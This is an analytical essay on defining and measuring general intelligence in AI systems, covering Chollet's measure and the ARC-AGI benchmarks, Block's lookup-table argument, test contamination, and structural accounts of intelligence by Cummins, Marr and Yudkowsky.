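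The measure is still operational. The evaluator chooses the tasks, records the training and scores the result, and nothing in the table explains why the quick learner retains more. But a final test is no longer enough to determine the score, because two programs that will behave identically from now on can have very different scores depending on how they came to behave that way. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards fast learning inside an environment, but it ignores what happened before the first observation. Chollet's measure also requires some knowledge of the system's internals, because P depends on what the starting state contains.

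The evaluator also has to decide when the history begins before the formula can give a definite score. For a language model, the training text counts as experience if the history begins with a blank network, but as priors if it begins with the released model. In the latter case, if the model can already do the task, G and the score are both close to zero, however quickly the model learned the task during training.

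Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula is incomputable. The choice of reference machine matters less here, because program lengths enter P and G as ratios, not as exponents. Someone still has to choose the scope and values, and Chollet calls that choice subjective.

His practical advice leaves out most of the mathematics. An evaluator should compare only systems that start with similar priors and can learn the same tasks to the same fixed level of skill. The system that needs less experience to reach that level is the more intelligent one.

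### Agents that can take on new tasks

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo made a related distinction between task-based and generalisation-based agents. Task-based agents do well at many tasks because developers have optimised them for each one. Generalisation-based agents can understand new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on earlier experience. Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, which has many uses but needs an appliance designed for each. His example of generalisation was GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained only to predict the next word, which also did well at other language tasks.

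Ngo expected task-based training to work well wherever data is plentiful, as in driving. He did not expect it to produce a good chief executive, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and their decisions depend on too much context to simulate. He also treated the distinction as a spectrum, since the boundaries between tasks are somewhat arbitrary. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then played against people, which could count as one task or two.

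If a model has read most of the internet and then handles an unfamiliar job, Ngo considers it a good example of generalisation. Chollet also takes the model's past into account, but his measure lowers its score for all the reading that helped with the job.

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has objected that narrow systems could be just as general if they could train other systems. A program that can only train specialists could produce one for each new task, and together they could cover as wide a range of tasks as any single generalist. In Chollet's vocabulary, the trainer is the intelligent system and the specialists are its skill programs, so his measure can be applied to the pair. But if the trainer needs a million examples for every new task, it still can't produce Ngo's chief executive. Models training other models is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6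 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a sister model, as Alberto Romero reported.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, favor specialized AI. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or to learn them, and by which tasks count. Their own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Like Majumdar, they consider people specialists too. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with ordinary chess software.

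Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's definition as inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. This objection concerns only his wording, since his formula always specifies its scope. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. But a measure can rank agents even if none of them gets a perfect score.

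Their measure also needs something like Chollet's P, because a system that has already practised something very similar will adapt quickly, and speed alone can't distinguish it from a better learner. The measure needs a unit for speed too, because one system may use fewer examples than another but far more electricity.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet published a test alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three tries to produce the second with every cell correct.

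The test doesn't calculate Chollet's formula; the score is the share of tasks solved. Instead, the test tries to limit the prior knowledge and experience that make up the formula's denominator. The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that small quantities can be counted. Each task offers very few examples, and 200 of the 1,000 tasks were secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured the tasks' generalisation difficulty or shown that scores predicted anything outside the test, and he worried that the tasks overlapped enough to allow shortcuts.

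The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a technical report from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, says that scaling up language models barely helped until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, with rules that interact or depend on what a symbol stands for. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. In a May 2025 paper, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task by the end of that year. A system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers reached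 54% at $30 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Cheap systems now score almost as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% with an open-source program that runs offline, up from 24.03% for the previous winner.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

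The scoring comes closer to Chollet's definition, because it counts how many actions a player uses on first meeting a game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level:

(human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and a level can't score above 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, not 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of about 7.8% therefore doesn't show that it solved fewer than one game in ten. A model that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would get the same score.

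*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report from the foundation, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two overlap only partly, because the formula counts moves but not the thinking between them or the training before the game.

The table gives the main results. A dash means that the sources here report no score.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
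|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | – | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | above 90% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 79% | – |

Gemini scored 0.37%, the highest of the four leading models the foundation tested at launch. The November figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize for both versions of Astra 6.2's score on the third test.

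### The model and its test setup

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves and cost $19,000 to run, compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

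An earlier model's result suggests that the model and the setup ("harness") both matter, but that the model matters more, contrary to the title of Ana Maria Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had run GPT-5.6 Sol with much the same two features, and it reached only 38.3%. If the setups are comparable, moving from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 adds 55 to 62 points, while changing the setup adds 31 to 37.

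Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores depend on the setup as well as the model. Astra scores 70.3% in the standard setup, where it has a notebook, and 100% in the adapted setup, where it has a working memory of its own reasoning. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and there Fable 5.2 leads Astra with 79%. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would be a mistake because the two scores come from different setups.

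Besides providing memory, some setups contain their builders' own understanding of a game. With a setup that researchers had made by hand for a game they already knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet had warned about skill gained this way. He now rules out setups that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general-purpose features available to every customer, as long as developers report the settings and the cost.

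### Better learning or similar practice

The foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles contributed to the rise in scores on the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how this could work. A developer has a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process millions of times. The test puzzles remain secret, but they resemble ones the model has already practised on. As evidence, the report cites a run in which Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours by ARC's private convention, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the convention.

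Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC data and had the two-dimensional layout of the grids built into it. After about four hours on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Its skill seems to come from specialised practice and built-in design, which makes a high score on ARC-AGI-1 weak evidence of general learning ability.

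The case for real learning is stronger on ARC-AGI-3. The designers kept the scored games secret and tried to make each one new. They treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. GPT-6 Astra still used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also saw it write down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invent a shorthand for planning its moves, which stored answers can't explain.

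Practice might still account for some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. A model that had trained on thousands of other small grid games could have learned to test each key in turn, look for what changes and write out the rules. That would make it very good at learning grid games but perhaps no better at learning an unfamiliar job. The rise shows that the newest models learn new games of this kind efficiently. Measuring their intelligence in Chollet's sense would also require P and E, which outsiders can't estimate without knowing what the models trained on.

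Researchers who control the training data can separate these possibilities. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a small network on Sudoku-like puzzles with various extra rules. They gave it the rules either as symbols or through two solved examples. On new combinations of familiar rules, the network solved 99% of puzzles with the symbols and 95% with the examples. They then tested rules whose components had never appeared together in training. With the symbols, the network did worse than one given no information about the rules, while the solved examples still helped. Gangloff and Hůla were able to trace the failure to gaps in the network's training because they had generated all the puzzles themselves.

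## Same behaviour, different insides

Two systems can give the same answer to every question on a test but reach those answers in different ways. Legg and Hutter's measure scores such systems equally, and so does any test battery. Chollet's measure can distinguish between them, but only by taking their training into account. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on what it does. His main example was an imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a list.

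### Block's table of replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacks a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first repairs the test as a definition of intelligence. He drops the judge because judges are unreliable. Some would reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, and many people were taken in by ELIZA, a short program that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions. He also allows for systems that could converse sensibly but don't want to, like the child who ticks boxes at random. The revised definition of intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not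 having more of it than someone else.

His argument against the repaired definition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that only looks up stored replies could have this capacity, for conversations up to any fixed length.
2. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
3. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

To build the machine, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always makes sense. The list is finite because people can type only so many letters in an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one and types its next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process. A more compact version is a branching table with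 one stored reply for each possible history of the judge's remarks.

Even the compact table is enormous. Suppose the judge can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 20 turns. There are 1,000 possible histories after one turn, a million after two, and 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, after 20. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom per reply would need roughly ten billion Earths.

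### Whether such a table could exist

The table would have to be far larger for realistic conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) considers a judge who may type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in 10,000 common words. He estimates that a single turn then allows about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ different messages. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. Over 50 exchanges, the table would have more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries.

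In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked how long a conversation the largest possible lookup table could handle. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, so every extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A table that filled the universe, with one bit in every cubic Planck length, would run out after 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add 0.6 seconds. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the machine couldn't consult distant parts of the table in time, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. At a more reasonable storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a table a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

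Block had anticipated this kind of objection, with his own estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that the definition is supposed to state what intelligence is, so one logically possible counterexample refutes it, even if it is physically impossible to build. That seems right about the definition, but Turing may not have been offering one, and a test can be good evidence of a property without defining it. Shieber's calculation shows that a real machine that converses sensibly for an hour can't be a pure table, which rules out one explanation of its success.

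Requiring the program to be smaller than the table doesn't rule out every unintelligent explanation. A smaller program has to take shortcuts, such as storing the judge's name once and reusing it instead of keeping a separate branch for every possible name. Block thought that a limited set of stored conversations combined with such shortcuts might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. McDermott answers that nobody has shown how to shrink the table enough without doing serious research on language and knowledge, and that a program built on that research would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

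One could amend the definition to require sensible replies from a system whose workload doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block credits the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and points out that anyone who adopts it accepts Block's own conclusion, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the amendment fails, and gives the counterexample of a computer that calculates the motion of every particle in your body and types whatever you would have typed. Its workload need not grow exponentially, but Block thinks it isn't intelligent. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and the intuition is much weaker here than for the table. Plenty of people would accept that a faithful simulation of someone thinking is itself thinking.

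### Whose intelligence the table displays

Block supports the second premise mostly by appealing to what we would say if we learned how the machine works. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. If the machine's table produces a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. But Block thinks a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, rather than merely displaying its programmers' intelligence.

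Block denies that the machine is intelligent because all it does is match strings and copy out the next line. An obvious objection is that the table contains plenty of intelligence, since something intelligent had to work out the replies. Block partly agrees, but he would still deny that the machine was intelligent if the same table had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no author.

McDermott tries to show that a table could keep the intelligence of whatever produced it. He starts with a hypothetical program that models a person, Aunt Bertha, well enough to count as intelligent. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, often rewrite a program to make it faster without changing what it does. They commonly replace a loop with its instructions written out once for each repetition. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, enough rewriting would turn Bertha's program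 into a gigantic set of rules of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that", equivalent to Block's table. The behaviour stays the same at every step, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence disappears.

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. Something important changes in McDermott's example, because the original program works out its reply during the conversation, while the finished table only retrieves it. Filling in the table requires working out Bertha's reply to every conversation she might have had. If working out replies made the original program intelligent, that work was finished before the test began.

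Other critics defend behaviour as the standard. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. In an earlier paper, Shieber argued that a Turing test can itself reveal the extra conditions that critics think intelligence requires.

Even if Block's argument succeeds, it shows only that certain kinds of processing, such as looking up ready-made replies, disqualify a system from being intelligent. He imagines Martians who talk and act as we do but whose minds work very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He suggests that the lookup table lacks a "richness" that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but says he wishes he could be more specific. A structural account of intelligence would need a more specific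 description of this richness.

### Searching for an answer and looking it up

The lookup table came up again in 2020, in the published comments on Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, where commenters discussed what makes a system an optimiser, roughly a system that searches through possible plans or actions for one that does well by some standard. Gleave objected to defining an optimiser by its implementation, because a table could behave identically without searching. If two systems would act the same in every situation, someone worried about their effects seems to have little reason to put them in different categories.

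Ngo answered that people need hypotheses about a system's cognition as soon as they try to explain why its skill fails to transfer to a new task. This is a good answer because, in practice, people see only part of any system's behaviour. Agent A's scores on four tasks could be explained by either a missing memory or a store of memorised answers, and the two explanations led to different predictions for the fifth task. Gleave's objection holds for systems known to behave identically in every situation, but no finite set of tests can establish that they do.

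Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, commented that a lookup table only moves the computation to an earlier stage. For example, programmers have computed tables that give the outcome of chess endings with up to seven pieces. A program that consults them plays those endings perfectly without looking ahead, because the programmers' computers did the search when the tables were built. If somebody adds an eighth piece or changes a rule, the tables are useless, but a program that can search may cope. In Tallinn's view, to understand where the skill came from, one should study the process that built the table.

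Garfinkel doubted there is a principled line between systems that optimise and systems that don't. Chess programs support this doubt, since many combine stored openings, search and endgame tables. But a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, and it would help to know how much of a program's play in a given position comes from search. Another commenter, Daniel, thought that purely behavioural approaches have a poor record. How a system works is a practical question for trained networks, because two of them can solve the same task with different algorithms.

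### Test answers in the training data

A language model can store the answers to a particular test, even though it isn't a table of every conversation. Evaluators call this contamination. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that test items are demonstrably present in the training text of models that take those tests. A score may therefore show only whether the model has seen the material. They conclude that outsiders can't work out how much contamination has inflated a score, because the training text is neither public nor fixed.

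That conclusion is too pessimistic, since evaluators can change the questions. Suppose that a model has stored the answers to a share m of the items and can solve a share c of the others. Its score on the original test is

m + (1 − m)c

If a model has stored 30% of the answers (m = 0.3) and gets half of the other items right (c = 0.5), it scores 65%. On new items of the same kind and difficulty it scores 50%, and researchers can calculate the share of stored answers from the gap. This works only if the new items are equally hard, and ensuring this is the main difficulty in designing such experiments.

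Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination, where models have already seen test problems in training, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about a thousand new problems to match GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, and checked that people solved both sets at similar rates. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the original problems word for word tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination doesn't explain much of their success at school arithmetic.

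Researchers found larger drops on harder mathematics. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) collects 522 problems from a university competition and makes new versions of 100 of them by changing variables and constants. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the altered problems. By the formula above, a model that had stored about a quarter of the answers would show this drop. The estimate is rough, because changing a constant can also make the algebra messier.

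A model can also memorise a method without learning when it applies. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in another mathematics benchmark in two ways. One kind of change kept the original method of solution valid, and the other made it fail. With the second kind, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 points and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. The models sometimes used the original method even though it no longer worked. Applying a memorised method is more general than looking up an answer, but it falls short of understanding the problem. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder, since a change that defeats the usual method often requires a more difficult one.

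Another kind of experiment removes information that a solver ought to need. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite medical tests by Gu and colleagues (2025) in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. The unchanged accuracy is worrying because a model that gives the right diagnosis without the evidence for it must be getting the answer from somewhere else, perhaps from memory or clues in the wording.

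These experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems. The method still applies to any model. A drop on altered items can rule out that the model solves every problem of that type in the same general way, though it doesn't by itself show what the mechanism is.

### The argument in *Nature*

The dispute over whether behaviour is enough now concerns existing systems. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that performance should settle whether a system is intelligent, and that language models already have general intelligence. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they observe that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive.

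Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The next tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third is more than we require of individual people.

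The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that a large enough lookup table could do any task done through a keyboard. He doesn't think it is bias to treat people and machines differently. When we judge that a stranger is intelligent, we already know that the stranger has a human brain and isn't getting the answers from a phone. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing fakes. This explains well why the same behaviour can be weaker evidence of intelligence in one case than in another. It doesn't show that the evidence from machines is too weak. That depends on how well the alternatives to intelligence explain what the machines do.

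The *Nature* article also defines some internal properties by behaviour. According to a passage quoted by another commenter, Ali Hasan, a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Block's table would qualify if it included enough "what if" questions. In the more usual sense, a world model is an internal representation that the system uses to make such predictions, and the table has none.

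Alfredo Vannacci's reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, with no need to infer understanding or intelligence. But knowing that a model produces text one piece at a time doesn't tell us how it chooses each piece. Bergen, one of the four authors in *Nature*, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence, just as a complete account of neurons wouldn't show that people don't think.

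Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer evidence that the processes differ. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. The difference is real, but it appeared in behaviour once the researchers asked for more than the final verdict, so Chen and colleagues could accept it and add a test of calibrated confidence to their tiers.

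Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a body of evidence is only as valid as the tests behind it, so each tier supports a claim about general intelligence only if it measures what its label suggests. As an example, they note that models that had mastered ARC-AGI-1 at first did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 too, so the example no longer shows a limit on what models can do, but it still shows that success on the first test didn't guarantee success on the second.

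The objection is strongest where the tests share a flaw. Tests with unrelated weaknesses can support one another, but not if all their answers are in the training data. Unsolved problems avoid that flaw because there is no finished answer to store. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. AI systems have since proved much more prominent conjectures, which can't be dismissed as obscure. Recombining known techniques is also a large part of what human mathematicians do.

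Chen and colleagues treat the lack of a detailed account of how the models work as a reason to rely on performance. Their critics Subasioglu and Subasioglu draw the opposite lesson, arguing that a field that can't explain its systems' abilities has no principled basis for deciding what to build next. They want evaluators to examine a system's architecture, and say that a system mimics a capacity if it shows the outward signs without the mechanism the capacity ordinarily requires. To apply that standard, evaluators need to know which mechanisms reasoning or understanding requires, and Block's Martians are a reason not to assume that only the human mechanisms could qualify.

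## Deriving general ability from simpler cognitive traits

Subasioglu and Subasioglu want evaluators to judge a system by its mechanism, which requires an account of what kind of mechanism produces intelligence. A structural account tries to provide this by breaking general ability down into simpler abilities, such as remembering and predicting. It must also show that these parts, arranged as it describes, would produce general ability. This is the hard step, and most proposals only partly achieve it.

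### Breaking an ability into parts

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the example of an assembly line. The line can make its product because each station can do one limited task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A recipe works similarly, except that one person does every step. Somebody who can't cook can still bake a cake by following instructions that each require no special skill.

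The abilities of each part can be explained by the abilities of its own parts. Biologists explain what an organism can do by what its circulatory and nervous systems can do, then explain those systems by what their organs can do, and stop when they reach abilities that follow from general physical laws. For example, an object rises through water if it weighs less than the water it displaces, and dividing the object into parts adds nothing to that explanation.

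Analysing a system's ability into the abilities of its parts can be accurate but explain very little. The sound of the circulatory system, for example, is made up of the noises of all its parts, but this explains one noise only by other noises. Cummins thinks an analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, because the organisation of the parts then has to explain how they produce the whole's ability. A computer can solve a logic problem, for instance, using parts that do something as simple and different as storing ones and zeros.

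When an ability is explained mainly by how a system is organised, what the system is made of matters less. Cummins finds it plausible that a person and a machine could solve a problem for much the same reason, although a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds for quite different reasons. If he is right, one structural account of intelligence might cover both brains and computers.

### How something could work and how it does work

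In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation for a system that processes information, using a cash register as his example. At the top level, the register does addition, which suits its purpose because a bill should come to the same total in whatever order the items are entered. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits column by column and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be gears or circuits.

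An answer at one level doesn't determine the answers at the levels below it. Legg and Hutter's measure applies only to the top level, because it specifies what an agent should achieve and allows any method of achieving it. A structural account has to address at least the middle level.

An explanation that derives general ability from simpler traits may still describe the wrong method. Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something could work and explaining how it does work. A cash register could add 800 to 900 by adding the digits in each column, or by counting up from 900 one at a time. Both explanations fit the answer, 1,700, but adding columns takes only a few steps and counting takes 800, so timing the register would probably show which method it uses.

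Cummins mentions the behaviourist John Watson, who explained a rat's run through a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, in which each movement triggers the next. Such a chain could get a rat to the food. But if experimenters flooded the maze, a rat that had learned only a chain of running movements should get lost, while one that had learned the layout should swim the right way. Cummins says Watson's analysis proved to be of limited value.

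An account of how intelligence could work may be enough for an engineer, because a working design is useful even if no animal has it. But explaining an existing brain or language model requires knowing the mechanism it actually uses.

### Naming a part and explaining it

A planning module explains how an agent reaches distant goals only if we specify what the module does. Otherwise, the explanation just attributes the agent's ability to one of its parts.

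McDermott complained about this habit in 1976. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) cites his argument, via the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. *Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename "state of mind" to "G1073", the program seems to know much less.

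In *Dreams of AI Design*, a 2008 essay collected on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, uses chess to show what a real explanation looks like. Saying that a chess program should make good moves, that good moves are likely to win, and that moves likely to win are prudent brings no one closer to writing the program. The idea that helps is minimax search, in which the program lists its possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, scores each resulting position, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

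| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance the pawn | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Move the knight | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The program moves the knight because 5 is the better of the two worst cases. Listing moves and comparing numbers don't require knowing what a good move is, so the analysis meets Cummins's standard well.

However, we still have to explain where the scores come from. In noughts and crosses, a program can search to the end of every game, where the rules determine the result. Chess has far too many continuations for this, so the program has to estimate the value of unfinished positions. Estimating them well takes some of the skill that the analysis was meant to explain. The explanation is still a large advance, partly because it shows exactly which part of the skill remains unexplained.

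### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, tried to give a structural account of all of general intelligence. He thought that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. In his view, intelligence is a system of many interdependent parts that do specialised internal jobs, much as the heart supplies the rest of the body with oxygen. The heart has no specific role in catching prey, but the body stops working without it.

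He describes five levels, each built on the one below, and illustrates them by asking the reader to picture a triangular light bulb.

| Level | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Program instructions, or neurons in a person | Neurons firing |
| Sensory modalities | Built-in systems such as vision | The mental picture |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
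| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | "Triangular light bulb" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, plan or design | Designing a lamp to hold the bulb |

When Yudkowsky tried this himself, he pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges. He suggests that his mind substituted a pyramid because a flat triangle conflicted with a solid bulb, then smoothed the edges because sharp glass is dangerous. All this took less than a second. He explicitly offers the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence, which is sensible because he also says that people can't observe most of the process.

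Yudkowsky's best argument for the lower levels is an analogy with addition. Engineers who wanted a machine to add 32-bit numbers but didn't know that numbers have digits would have to store every sum as a separate fact, which takes 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. An ordinary circuit adds the same numbers by applying a short rule to each pair of bits and carrying. He thinks that many AI projects of his day stored facts about the world separately, as those engineers would store sums. A system that can picture a journey, for example, can work out that someone who has travelled from A to B and from B to C has travelled from A to C, so it doesn't need to store this or countless similar facts.

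This counts as a derivation because it shows how one simple mechanism can replace an unlimited list of facts. Yudkowsky also explains how planning could grow out of modelling. A model might at first only match current sensory input. It becomes more useful if it predicts the next input, and more useful again if the system can choose between actions by their predicted results. In the most demanding case, the system starts from a target result and works backwards to the actions needed.

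The derivation is much less detailed at the level of concepts. Yudkowsky says that an account of concepts must explain how they apply to mental images, how they combine and how a system can learn them from experience in a reasonable computing time. He expects solving these problems together to be far harder than solving them separately. His proposal describes how conflicts between features might pass up and down the layers of a mental image, but he calls it a framework for specific methods, which he mostly leaves open. He also says that a project needs the right five levels to succeed, not just any five.

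Yudkowsky later criticised the account himself. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls a reader asking whether his design for AI stayed too close to the human mind. He had replied that people couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. He now compares this to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers. He says that people who really understand something can usually rebuild it in almost any shape.

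By then his central idea was the optimisation process, meaning anything that pushes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. This definition covers far more than human thought, but it specifies less about structure. Natural selection, for example, is an optimisation process with no model of the future.

### Subproblems that different tasks share

In a later account of general intelligence, Yudkowsky starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, but they can learn far more. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

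Yudkowsky's explanation is that tasks that look very different share many subproblems. Sailing a ship and forging a sword both require a person to arrange small actions into larger ones and to correct movements as they happen, though an ancient Greek would have thought the two skills unrelated. If human brains do this better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better at sailing, forging and fighting without having evolved a separate ability for each. Yudkowsky admits that the example is greatly oversimplified.

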